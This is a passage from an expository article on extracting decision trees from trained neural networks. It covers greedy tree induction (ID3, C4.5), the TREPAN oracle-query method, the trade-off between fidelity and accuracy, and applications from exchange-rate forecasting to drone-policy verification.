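# Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks: the local-optimum problem and projection-based induction

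## Neural networks, decision trees and what it means to extract one from the other

Rule extraction produces a readable set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, from a trained neural network. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to examples until the model classifies new cases with few mistakes. A doctor who looks at those numbers learns almost nothing about why the model classified one patient as "disease" and another as healthy. A decision tree also classifies cases, but it uses a short series of tests on the inputs, such as whether cholesterol exceeds 200, that the doctor can follow by hand.

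The first method for extracting rules from neural networks dates from 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023). They found many more methods from the 1990s, then a decline, possibly because interest in neural networks itself fell, and a revival in recent years. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) ranks explanation to the user as the main motive for rule extraction, with the ability to inspect a system's internal states a close second, and considers that ability mandatory before such systems are used in air traffic control, power plants or surgery.

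One can also grow a decision tree directly from the data, without training a network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, argues that training a network first is worthwhile because networks predict new cases better than trees do on some problems, and a tree modelled on a good network can then outperform one grown from the data alone. Even when the tree is modelled on a network, most methods build it by adding one test at a time and never revisit earlier tests, so the finished tree may be much worse than the best tree of its size. Vitaly Schetinin and colleagues proposed a remedy for this problem in 2004 and 2005.

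### What a trained network computes

A feed-forward network consists of simple units in layers, and signals run in one direction, from the inputs to the outputs. The units of the input layer hold the values of the features, which are the measured properties of the case. Every unit above them takes the activations $a_j$ of the units below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, and adds a bias $\theta_i$:

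$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i$$

A transfer function then turns this sum into the unit's own activation. A common choice is the logistic function,

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-net_i}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and behaves like a softened on-off switch. At the top of the network a decision procedure converts activations into a class. With one output unit, the procedure may be to answer "yes" whenever the activation exceeds 0.5; with one unit per class, it picks the class whose unit has the highest activation.

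A network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs can separate classes only with a flat boundary (a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions). Hidden layers, which sit between the inputs and outputs, transform the inputs into new coordinates in which a flat boundary separates the classes better. Training changes the weights and biases in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels of the training examples. The usual procedure, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to classes.

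Craven gives an example small enough to check by hand. Five yes-no inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, feed one output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and the unit switches on when the total exceeds zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The other two inputs can only add to that, so the answer is "yes" whatever their values. Three rules of this kind describe the network completely:

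- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$, then yes;
- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$, then yes;
- if $x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$, then yes.

Of the 32 possible inputs, the network answers "yes" to eight, and the three rules cover exactly those eight.

Networks of useful size are hard to understand by reading their weights. Typical networks in the mid-1990s already had hundreds or thousands of them. Hidden units also make the effect of one input depend on the values of others, so nobody can read that effect off a single weight. A concept that a person would recognise often corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in several such patterns.

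### How a tree classifies

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, starting at the root. The outcome of each test determines which branch to follow, and each branch leads either to another test or to a leaf, which specifies the class.

The standard illustration comes from Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, the paper that describes the tree-growing program ID3. The data are 14 Saturday mornings. Nine belong to class P, meaning that they suit some unspecified activity, and five belong to class N. Four features describe each morning: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. A tree with three tests and five leaves classifies all 14 correctly, and each path from root to leaf reads as a rule:

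- if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is high, then N;
- if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is normal, then P;
- if the outlook is overcast, then P;
- if the outlook is rain and it is windy, then N;
- if the outlook is rain and it is not windy, then P.

Temperature never appears, because the tree gets every morning right without it.

Craven's five-input network also has an exact equivalent in tree form:

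```
x1 false: no
x1 true:
    x5 false:
        x2 true: yes
        x2 false:
            x3 true: yes
            x3 false: no
    x5 true:
        x2 false: no
        x2 true:
            x3 true: yes
            x3 false: no
```

This is a small example of rule extraction, and the extraction is perfect. It also shows a disadvantage of trees. Unlike Craven's three rules, the paths of a tree cannot overlap, so the tests on $x_2$ and $x_3$ have to appear twice.

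An exact copy is harder to get when the inputs are real-valued. Each test in a tree usually compares one input with a threshold. This is called an axis-parallel split, and it cuts the input space at right angles to that input's axis. A network's decision boundary is generally slanted or curved, so a tree of axis-parallel splits can follow it only as a staircase, and a closer match requires more steps.

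### Growing a tree greedily

The common way to build a tree from examples is greedy induction, which starts at the root, picks the test that looks best there, splits the examples by its outcomes, and repeats the process within each group. It never revises a test already in place. ID3 works this way, as does its successor C4.5, which Craven describes in detail.

At each node, C4.5 first lists candidate tests. For a feature with a few distinct values, it considers a test with one branch per value. For a numerical feature, it considers two-way tests of the form "at most $t$, or more than $t$", where each threshold $t$ is a value that occurs among the examples at that node.

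To rank the candidates the program needs a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. If $S$ is the group and $p_j$ the share of it that belongs to class $j$, the measure is the entropy

$$info(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

in bits. It is 0 when all examples share a class and 1 when two classes are equally frequent. A test $T$ that divides $S$ into groups $S_1, \dots, S_n$ leaves an average entropy of

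$$info_T(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\, info(S_i)$$

and the information gain of the test is the drop from one to the other, $gain(T) = info(S) - info_T(S)$.

For Quinlan's 14 mornings, the entropy at the root is

$$-\tfrac{9}{14}\log_2\tfrac{9}{14} - \tfrac{5}{14}\log_2\tfrac{5}{14} = 0.940 \text{ bits.}$$

Outlook divides the mornings into five sunny ones (two P, three N), four overcast ones (all P) and five rainy ones (three P, two N). The sunny and rainy groups each have an entropy of 0.971 and the overcast group has 0. The weighted average is (5/14)(0.971) + (4/14)(0) + (5/14)(0.971), or about 0.694, and the gain is therefore about 0.246 bits. The other features do worse:

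| Test at the root | Class counts in each branch (P, N) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| outlook | sunny 2, 3; overcast 4, 0; rain 3, 2 | 0.246 |
| humidity | high 3, 4; normal 6, 1 | 0.151 |
| windy | true 3, 3; false 6, 2 | 0.048 |
| temperature | hot 2, 2; mild 4, 2; cool 3, 1 | 0.029 |

Outlook becomes the root. Its overcast branch is pure, so it ends in a leaf. When the gains are recalculated for the five sunny mornings, humidity separates the classes completely and gains the full 0.971 bits, while temperature gains 0.571 and wind only 0.020. Among the rainy mornings, wind separates the classes completely, although it looked nearly useless at the root.

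The program chooses numerical thresholds with the same calculation. Suppose five patients have cholesterol readings of 170, 190, 205, 230 and 260, and the first two are healthy while the other three are ill. Splitting at 170, 190, 205 or 230 gains 0.322, 0.971, 0.420 or 0.171 bits respectively, so the program splits at 190.

The measure is biased toward features with many values. Quinlan shows that dividing one value of a feature into two finer values can never lower the gain, even when the finer division is meaningless. By default, C4.5 uses a corrected version, the gain ratio.

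C4.5 stops splitting a node and makes it a leaf when all its examples share a class, when no test would leave a minimum number of examples in at least two branches, or when no candidate tests remain. Quinlan's ID3 can also apply a chi-square test, because a feature with random values will almost always show some gain by chance. With this test, ID3 accepts a feature only if it can reject, with very high confidence (99 percent, for example), the hypothesis that the feature is unrelated to the class.

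Errors in the data make such precautions necessary. Mislabelling one of the overcast mornings as N instead of P increases the size of the smallest tree that fits all 14 examples from 8 nodes to 12. C4.5 therefore also prunes the finished tree. It replaces a test with a leaf or one of the branches below it if the error rate on the training examples stays within a confidence interval around the old rate.

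This procedure takes little computation, and the work grows in proportion to the number of examples, the number of features and the number of tests in the tree. The trees can also be accurate. In a chess problem with 715 distinct positions, trees grown from a random fifth of them classified over 84 percent of the rest correctly. Always naming the more common class would be right about 65 percent of the time. Quinlan mentions the alternative of generating every correct tree and keeping the simplest, but this is feasible only for small problems. ID3 is faster, but it "cannot guarantee that better trees have not been overlooked".

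### Inside the network or outside it

Greedy induction needs labelled examples, and an extraction method has to get its information from a network. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a classification of extraction methods that is still in use. It has five dimensions, including the form of the rules and the computation needed to produce them, but later surveys mostly sort methods by only one, the extent to which a method uses the network's internal structure.

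Decompositional methods use the weights and bias of each hidden and output unit to derive rules for when that unit switches on. They then combine these into rules that run from the inputs to the outputs. In an example from Craven, one hidden unit is on if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, another if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are, and a third if $x_5$ is. The output is on if any hidden unit is. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule shows that the output is on if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are true, or if $x_5$ is true. Deriving these rules assumes that each hidden unit is always close to fully on or fully off, but a logistic unit can also take values in between.

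Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and use only its inputs and outputs. Diederich describes the simplest method for support vector machines, another kind of opaque classifier: train the classifier on one part of the data, use it to label a second part, and grow a tree on those labels instead of the true ones. TREPAN, a more elaborate algorithm that Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, also generates new inputs and uses the network as an "oracle" to label them. Pedagogical methods work on any classifier that returns an answer, but they miss any behavior that the chosen inputs don't reveal.

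Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. They examine the network's units but write rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. The boundary between the categories is not sharp. In a survey of models that combine networks with trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) classify as pedagogical a method that removes insignificant input units from the trained network before growing the tree, even though identifying those units requires examining the network.

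The three families differ in where they get their information. A method from any of them may then grow the tree with the same greedy procedure, so switching families does not protect against a badly chosen early split.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted tree has two things it could match: the network, or the truth. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives both measures as formulas. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's answer for input $x$, $f_R(x)$ the answer of the extracted rules or tree, and $h(x)$ the correct label. Over a set of test inputs,

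$$fidelity = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

$$accuracy = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

Fidelity is thus the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the network, and accuracy the share on which it is right. The two can come apart a long way. Suppose there are two classes and 100 test cases:

| Cases the network gets right | What the tree does | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | copies every answer, mistakes included | 100% | 60% |
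| 60 | gets all 100 cases right | 60% | 100% |
| 60 | corrects 30 of the network's mistakes and makes 30 new ones | 40% | 60% |
| 98 | gets all 100 cases right | 98% | 100% |

The third row is a warning against comparing accuracies alone. Tree and network score the same there and disagree on most of the cases.

Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network gets a test case wrong, because giving the network's answer lowers the tree's accuracy and giving the correct answer lowers its fidelity. In earlier work, Zhou and colleagues had found that one configuration of their extraction algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The usual criteria gave no reason to prefer either. Several groups had also found that extracted rules predicted new cases better than the network they came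 from. Pushing such rules towards perfect fidelity would lower their accuracy towards the network's.

The conflict matters more when the network is wrong more often. By definition, the accuracy of the tree and the accuracy of the network can differ by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree. If the network errs on 2 percent of cases, as in the last row of the table, a perfect copy and a perfect classifier are two points apart on either measure, and a small tree will usually lose more than that because of its size. If the network errs on 40 percent, the choice between copying it and classifying correctly becomes the main consideration.

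Both measures also depend on the test inputs, and a single percentage can hide a failure on a rare class. Diederich reports a tree grown on a support vector machine's classifications of 120 business news articles, only eight of which had the target emotional tone. The tree disagreed with the machine on 1.7 percent of the articles used to grow it. In cross-validation, which tests each tree on articles not used to grow it, the disagreement rose to 13.3 percent, and the trees missed practically all the articles with the target tone. A tree with one leaf that always predicted "other emotion" would have disagreed on only 6.7 percent.

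The 1995 survey added two criteria to these, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Size only roughly indicates what a person can understand, but Diederich's remark that very large rule sets explain little or nothing is hard to dispute. The need to keep trees small makes extraction difficult, because a tree of unlimited size could closely approximate almost any network.

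### Describing the network or replacing it

Zhou traces the conflict between fidelity and accuracy to a confusion about purpose. Some people extract a tree to understand a network they will go on using, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. The tree should then be assessed only on its fidelity, not its accuracy. Being more accurate than the network is a defect in such a tree, because it hides the mistakes that someone examining the network would most want to see.

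Other people want a classifier that is both accurate and readable, and train a network only to help them get one. This is rule extraction *using* neural networks, which Zhou regards as the principal goal of the field. They can discard the network once they have the tree. They should judge the tree on accuracy and not on fidelity, because there is no merit in agreeing with a network where it is wrong. Consistency and comprehensibility matter for both purposes.

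The advice has had a mixed reception. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still list fidelity and accuracy side by side as measures of rule quality, and Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, complains that many researchers continue to judge their models by ad hoc mixtures of conflicting criteria. Bewley agrees with Zhou that no coherent halfway point exists. That seems too strong for ordinary classification with a good network, where a tree that scores well on one measure will also score well on the other, whether or not its maker intended it. It is more convincing for systems that act over time. In earlier experiments, Bewley and colleagues trained trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees agreed with the program they imitated on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding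 crashes. A slight difference in steering takes the car to positions the program would never have reached, and agreement on the positions the program did reach doesn't show what the tree will do there.

A method that uses a network to obtain a better tree can discard the examples the network got wrong. Schetinin and colleagues propose removing from the training data every example that the trained network misclassifies. The network's answers match the correct labels on the remaining examples, so the tree's fidelity to the network equals its accuracy there, though not on new cases.

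## Growing a tree from the network's answers

Discarding misclassified examples leaves fewer to grow a tree from. TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) instead adds examples, using the network as an oracle to label them. It can also extract a tree from several networks whose outputs are combined.

### The network as an oracle

TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer, so the tree has to reproduce any mistakes the network makes on those examples. It then grows the tree from the root down, much as C4.5 does, but with a remedy for the shortage of data that ordinary tree growing faces at deeper splits. The Cleveland heart-disease dataset, one of the test problems, has 303 patients. Four levels of two-way splits divide them into 16 groups of about 19, and a choice among 13 features based on so few patients is partly luck.

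TREPAN requires a minimum number of inputs at a node before it chooses a test. Craven and Shavlik used 1,000 in their 1996 experiments, and Craven used 10,000 in most of the thesis experiments. If 19 training examples reach a node and the minimum is 1,000, TREPAN generates the other 981 and labels them with the network.

Each new input has to be one that would actually arrive at that node, so it must satisfy every test on the path from the root. To make the inputs realistic as well, TREPAN estimates how often each value of each feature occurs. For a feature with a few distinct values, it counts them in the training data. For a numerical feature, it places a small bell curve on each of the $m$ observed values $\mu_j$ and averages the curves:

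$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

It then draws a value for each feature separately, within the range that the path allows.

In an example from Craven, an input reaches a certain node only if $x_1 > 0.4$ and either $x_1 < 0.6$ or $x_2$ is true. Before these restrictions, $x_1$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is true half the time. The program first restricts $x_1$ to the range from 0.4 to 1. Within that range, $x_1$ is below 0.6 with probability 1/3, and $x_2$ is true with probability 1/2, so the program randomly chooses which of these two conditions to enforce, in the ratio 2 to 3. Suppose it chooses to make $x_2$ true. It then draws $x_1$ from the permitted range, gets 0.65, and runs the network on that input.

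This shortcut distorts the sample a little. In the example, it makes $x_2$ true 80 percent of the time, while $x_2$ is true in only 75 percent of the inputs that meet both requirements. Drawing the features separately is a more serious weakness, because real features depend on one another. For example, drawing age and height independently will produce some toddlers with adult heights, which the network never saw in training. TREPAN partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples at a node when they differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

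### Tests that count conditions

A node in a TREPAN tree can test several conditions at once instead of comparing one feature with one value. It does this with an m-of-n test, which lists $n$ conditions and is true when at least $m$ of them hold. For instance, 2-of-{$x_1$, not $x_2$, $x_3$} is true if $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false, if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true, or if $x_2$ is false and $x_3$ is true. In general, an m-of-n test replaces $\binom{n}{m}$ ordinary "and" rules, one for each way to choose $m$ conditions from $n$.

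Tests of this form suit neural networks, whose units add up evidence from many inputs. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit with four inputs that takes four ordinary rules to describe but only one counting test, 3-of-{a, b, c, not d}. The test matches the unit exactly only when the conditions matter equally, because it gives them all the same weight.

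There are too many m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN starts from the single condition with the highest information gain and adds conditions one at a time. With each addition it can leave $m$ alone, which makes the test easier to pass, or raise $m$ by one, which makes it harder. It keeps the two best tests found so far, because a single one may not grow into the right test. For example, suppose the network answers "yes" when at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are false. The conditions "$x_1$ is true" and "$x_1$ is false" have the same gain, but only the second can grow into the right test. TREPAN accepts an addition only if a chi-square test shows that it divides the inputs in a significantly different way, and at the end it drops any condition whose removal doesn't reduce the gain.

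TREPAN also does not allow two m-of-n tests on the same path to share a feature. Without this rule, finding an input that satisfies every test on the path could be computationally very hard.

### Which node to split next

C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts another. TREPAN instead keeps a list of all the current leaves and splits the one with the most room for improvement, which it measures as

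$$f(N) = reach(N) \times (1 - fidelity(N))$$

$reach(N)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node $N$, and $fidelity(N)$ is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product $reach(N) \times (1 - fidelity(N))$ is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at that leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and agrees with the network on 95 percent of them scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10 percent and agrees on 60 percent scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first.

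A node stays a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer to everything that reaches it. Craven derives how many unanimous answers this requires. To be confident at level $1-\alpha$ that at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the inputs belongs to one class, the program needs

$$m_L = \frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

inputs without a single exception, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With both parameters at 0.05, the setting in the 1996 paper, the formula gives 52.

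The user can also limit the number of tests in the tree. Since TREPAN adds one test at a time, it produces a series of trees, each extending the one before. The thesis version returns the tree with the highest fidelity on a held-out set of examples.

### Results on standard datasets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. They limited TREPAN to 15 tests per tree. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages of cases not used in training.

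| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Tests in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions in those tests | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

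The extracted trees recovered about 80 percent of the network's advantage over C4.5 on heart disease, about half on promoters and voting, and under a third on protein coding. The improvement doesn't come from the m-of-n tests alone. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which grows trees with m-of-n tests directly from the data, and it beat C4.5 on only two of the four problems. TREPAN beat both programs on all four, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters.

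Craven's thesis extends the comparison to six problems, with larger trees and more queries. Fidelity ranged from 89.1 to 96.8 percent. The extracted trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly grown tree on five problems. The exception was predicting the stress of letters in English words, where an improved ID2-of-3 reached 85.3 percent accuracy and TREPAN reached 83.9. Craven attributes this largely to the size limit, since the ID2-of-3 trees had 137 tests on average and TREPAN's had 26. On promoters, the extracted trees contained about 105 conditions, compared with seven in the C4.5 trees, because the networks gave significant weight to many of their 57 inputs and a short tree cannot represent that.

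These comparisons somewhat favour extraction, because Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks predict better than trees. The choice is reasonable, since there is little point in extracting a tree from a network that a directly grown tree beats. But the results give no reason to expect an improvement on other problems.

### The dollar–mark exchange rate

Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark, without intending to extract rules from it. The data ran from January 1985 to January 1994 and were split into 1,607 days for training, 535 for validation and a final 216 for testing. Each day had 69 features, including interest rates, stock indices and currency futures. During training, Weigend and colleagues removed many of the network's connections, and the finished network used only 20 of the features. Craven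 applied TREPAN to a simplified version of the network's task, predicting whether the rate would rise or fall the next day.

| Method | Accuracy on test days (%) | Tests in tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as yesterday | 52.8 | – | – |
| C4.5 | 52.8 | 103 | 103 |
| Improved ID2-of-3 | 59.3 | 78 | 303 |
| TREPAN | 60.6 | 5 | 14 |
| Network | 61.6 | – | – |

With only 216 test days, each of these accuracies has a standard error of more than three percentage points, and none of the differences in accuracy is significant at the 5 percent level. The difference in size is much clearer.

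The tree agreed with the network on about 80 percent of days. It reached that level with its first test, and further tests hardly improved the agreement. Craven found this disappointing, but noted that simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned almost the same profits over time as trading on the network's. The suggested explanation is that many of the network's forecasts were close to zero. On such days a tiny change in the inputs changes the forecast from "up" to "down", so the tree often gets the direction wrong, but little money is at stake.

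Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, describe the extracted tree as comprehensible. Its root is a test that passes if at least five of ten conditions hold. For example, one condition requires a measure of the dollar–mark rate against mark futures to exceed 0.17, and another requires a measure of the dollar–franc rate against Swiss franc futures to be below 0.39. Kovalerchuk and Vityaev, in *Data Mining in Finance*, object that this test stands for 252 ordinary rules, the number of ways to choose five conditions from ten. They doubt that it is easier to understand than the trees grown directly from the data, and consider m-of-n tests readable only when $m$ and $n$ are small.

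Their arithmetic needs a small correction. Two of the ten conditions are thresholds on the same Swiss franc measure (below 0.39 and below 0.16), which makes some of the rules redundant. Removing those leaves 182 rules, but the objection still holds. If the ten conditions were independent, a tree with one condition per test would need 461 tests to reproduce the root alone, more than four times the size of the whole C4.5 tree.

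Even so, counting rules exaggerates the difficulty. A person can apply the root test by going down the ten conditions and counting how many hold, as a doctor does with a symptom checklist, without listing any combinations. The test is harder to explain, because it doesn't show why five conditions are enough or whether some combinations of five matter more than others, and a trader would probably want to know both. Craven judged comprehensibility by tree size and did not test it on readers, so the experiment cannot settle the dispute.

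### Other ways of choosing the queries

Later methods still use the network as an oracle but change the kind of tree or the inputs on which they run the network. ExTree, by Dancey and colleagues, generates inputs in the same way as TREPAN but uses only tests on single features, which are easier to read. It grows a large tree branch by branch and then prunes it as C4.5 does. In the thesis *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) found that ExTree's fidelity and accuracy on an artificial problem rose as it received more generated inputs. An evaluation on 16 real datasets confirmed that the thesis's algorithms can extract trees that predict better than trees grown directly from the data.

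Dancey and colleagues still saw a significant gap between networks and the trees that TREPAN and ExTree extracted from them. Their next program, ExLMT, makes the leaves more powerful. In a logistic model tree, a leaf doesn't give every input the same class. It contains a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$y = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i}}$$

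ExLMT fits a formula of this kind to all the data, including the generated inputs, before it makes any split. After each split, it refines the formula for each branch using only the inputs that reach that branch. The boundary inside a leaf can therefore be slanted, even though each test above it compares one feature with one threshold. On 12 standard datasets, ExLMT was more accurate and more faithful to the network than both C4.5 and ExTree. However, the reader has to interpret a set of weights at every leaf, which is a smaller version of the problem that rule extraction is supposed to solve.

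ANN-DT, which Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published in 1999, interpolates new inputs from the training examples. This helps keep the queries in regions where data exist and avoids some of the implausible combinations produced by drawing each feature separately. Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya's *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* searches for useful inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates so far. The algorithm queries the network to find prototypes, a second step selects some of them, and a standard program such as ID3 grows the tree from the selection. A tree grown from prototypes may be simpler, but the prototypes may not be as common as real cases, so the tree's fidelity on them is a poor guide to its fidelity in use.

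Two programs extend TREPAN more directly. Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*, let an input belong partly to several branches and add more rules of thumb for generating data. Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, compare the accuracy and comprehensibility of their enhanced version with those of C4.5 and a TREPAN limited to single-feature tests.

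### Trees for control systems and network security

A network that controls a machine outputs actions instead of classes. In 1996, Craven tried TREPAN on a network that Crites and Barto had trained to decide whether an elevator in a simulated ten-storey building should stop at the next floor or continue. A tree with four tests chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 percent of situations, depending on the traffic. The network also estimated how good each action was, and Craven found that nearly all the disagreements were in situations where its estimates for stopping and continuing were about equal. This supports the similar explanation for the exchange-rate tree, which Craven could not check as directly.

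In such systems a wrong action can take the tree to situations for which it has no examples, as in Bewley's car-driving experiments. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree take control. It records the situations the tree reaches and what the network would have done in each, then grows a new tree with these cases included. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. TREPAN has to estimate which inputs are realistic, whereas VIPER gets them from the simulator.

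Trustee, which Jacobs and colleagues published in 2022, extracts trees from models that classify network traffic, for instance as malicious or harmless. The trees showed that several published models had learned shortcuts from accidents of how their training data were collected, instead of the behaviour they were supposed to detect. The problem had been hidden by the models' high accuracy on test data from the same source. A tree doesn't have to copy the model completely to be useful here, because a top test that depends on something that should be irrelevant is reason enough to investigate.

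In recent work, engineers have also extracted trees mainly so that software can check them. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained networks to steer small teams of simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones exchange messages and try to reach three targets without colliding. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 situations together with the action that the network chose in each, and grew trees from them with CART, another standard greedy program. Fidelity for teams of five drones rose with the maximum depth of the tree, meaning the number of tests on its longest path:

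| Maximum depth | Fidelity (%) | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2 | – |
| 12 | 95.4 | – |
| 15 | 97.9 | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3 | about 4,200 |

The figure for depth 15 varied by about 1.2 points between training runs. Nobody can read 1,800 tests as an explanation. Farooq and Iqbal instead pass the whole tree to a program that calculates the probability of events such as collisions, and recommend that human auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 tests that lead to dangerous decisions.

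The tree's high fidelity does not guarantee that the network is safe. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if the two disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of decisions over $H$ steps, the network's probability of a bad event is at most $H\epsilon$ higher than the tree's. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, $H\epsilon$ is 4.2, so the bound is useless here because no probability can exceed 1. They therefore also simulated the network. The collision rates were close, at 0.3 percent for the tree and 0.2 percent for the network, but the rates of reaching all three targets differed more, at 43.8 and 48.2 percent.

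The choice of features affected fidelity more than the last few levels of depth did. When the tree could use only the 14 raw measurements each drone receives, its fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2 percent. Adding spatial features such as distances raised it to 89.4 percent, message features to 94.7, and task features to 97.9. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 more than doubled the size of the tree and raised fidelity by 0.4 percentage points.

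### What more queries can and cannot repair

To test whether generated inputs helped, Craven ran TREPAN with only the training examples, labeled by the network. The trees were clearly less faithful to the network on heart disease, promoters and word stress. On heart disease and promoters, fidelity often fell as the trees grew, as would be expected if TREPAN was choosing its later tests from too few examples. Removing the generated inputs made little difference on protein coding and voting. The protein-coding data already contained 20,000 examples, so a shortage was unlikely there.

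On the sixth problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the queries reduced fidelity from over 95 percent to 89.3 percent. The features of this problem depend strongly on one another, and TREPAN generated misleading inputs because it drew each feature separately. Sampling every possible value with equal probability reduced fidelity even further on this problem, and also reduced it on heart disease and word stress. Extra queries therefore help when examples are scarce and the generated inputs resemble real ones.

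Even a large fixed dataset can leave few examples at each leaf. In the drone study, 100,000 examples divided among about 1,800 leaves average 56 per leaf, and the average falls to 24 at depth 20. Generating inputs for particular nodes, as TREPAN does, might improve the lower tests in these trees, but the small gain from the extra depth suggests that fidelity has little room to improve.

Even with more queries, the program still chooses each test greedily. If Quinlan's data had a million more Saturday mornings in the same proportions, the information gain of wind at the root would still be 0.048 bits, even though wind is useful later for classifying rainy mornings. A larger sample makes the estimate of a test's immediate gain more reliable, but it does not show which splits the test would make possible further down the tree.

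TREPAN's other features only partly overcome this limitation. An m-of-n test can combine several conditions that look weak individually, and Craven suggests that this makes the program less short-sighted than one limited to single features. However, the search for such a test is also greedy, except that it keeps two candidates instead of one. Splitting the most promising leaf first changes the order in which leaves are split, not how their tests are chosen. When Craven instead grew the tree one level at a time, fidelity was about the same on all six problems. The main benefit of splitting the most promising leaf first was finer control over the tree's size.

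The exchange-rate tree shows how hard it is to identify the cause of low fidelity. Craven tried minimum samples of up to 10,000 inputs per node and trees of up to 31 tests, yet fidelity stayed near 80 percent. A shortage of data at the nodes is therefore an unlikely cause. The cause could be poor early choices, unrealistic queries, or a network boundary too irregular for any small tree. Deciding among these would require knowing the best tree of that size, which TREPAN cannot find.

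Craven cites a proof by Kearns and Mansour that greedy tree growing can reach any desired accuracy, provided that some available test always does slightly better than guessing, however one weights the inputs. Under that condition, greedy choices need not prevent an extracted tree from reaching high fidelity if it can keep growing. But the proof does not show that TREPAN will reach high fidelity efficiently, and a very large tree would be of little use to a reader.

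TREPAN uses its queries only to measure the gain of each test more precisely, so it can still make the same bad early splits as C4.5. A different algorithm can do more with queries. Bshouty proved in 1993 that a program allowed to query an oracle can efficiently learn any function that a reasonably small decision tree represents, if all the features are yes-or-no. But Bshouty's algorithm returns layers of "and" and "or" operations instead of a tree, and its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the function exactly, which may be enormous for a real network.

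## Building a tree from the network's weights and units

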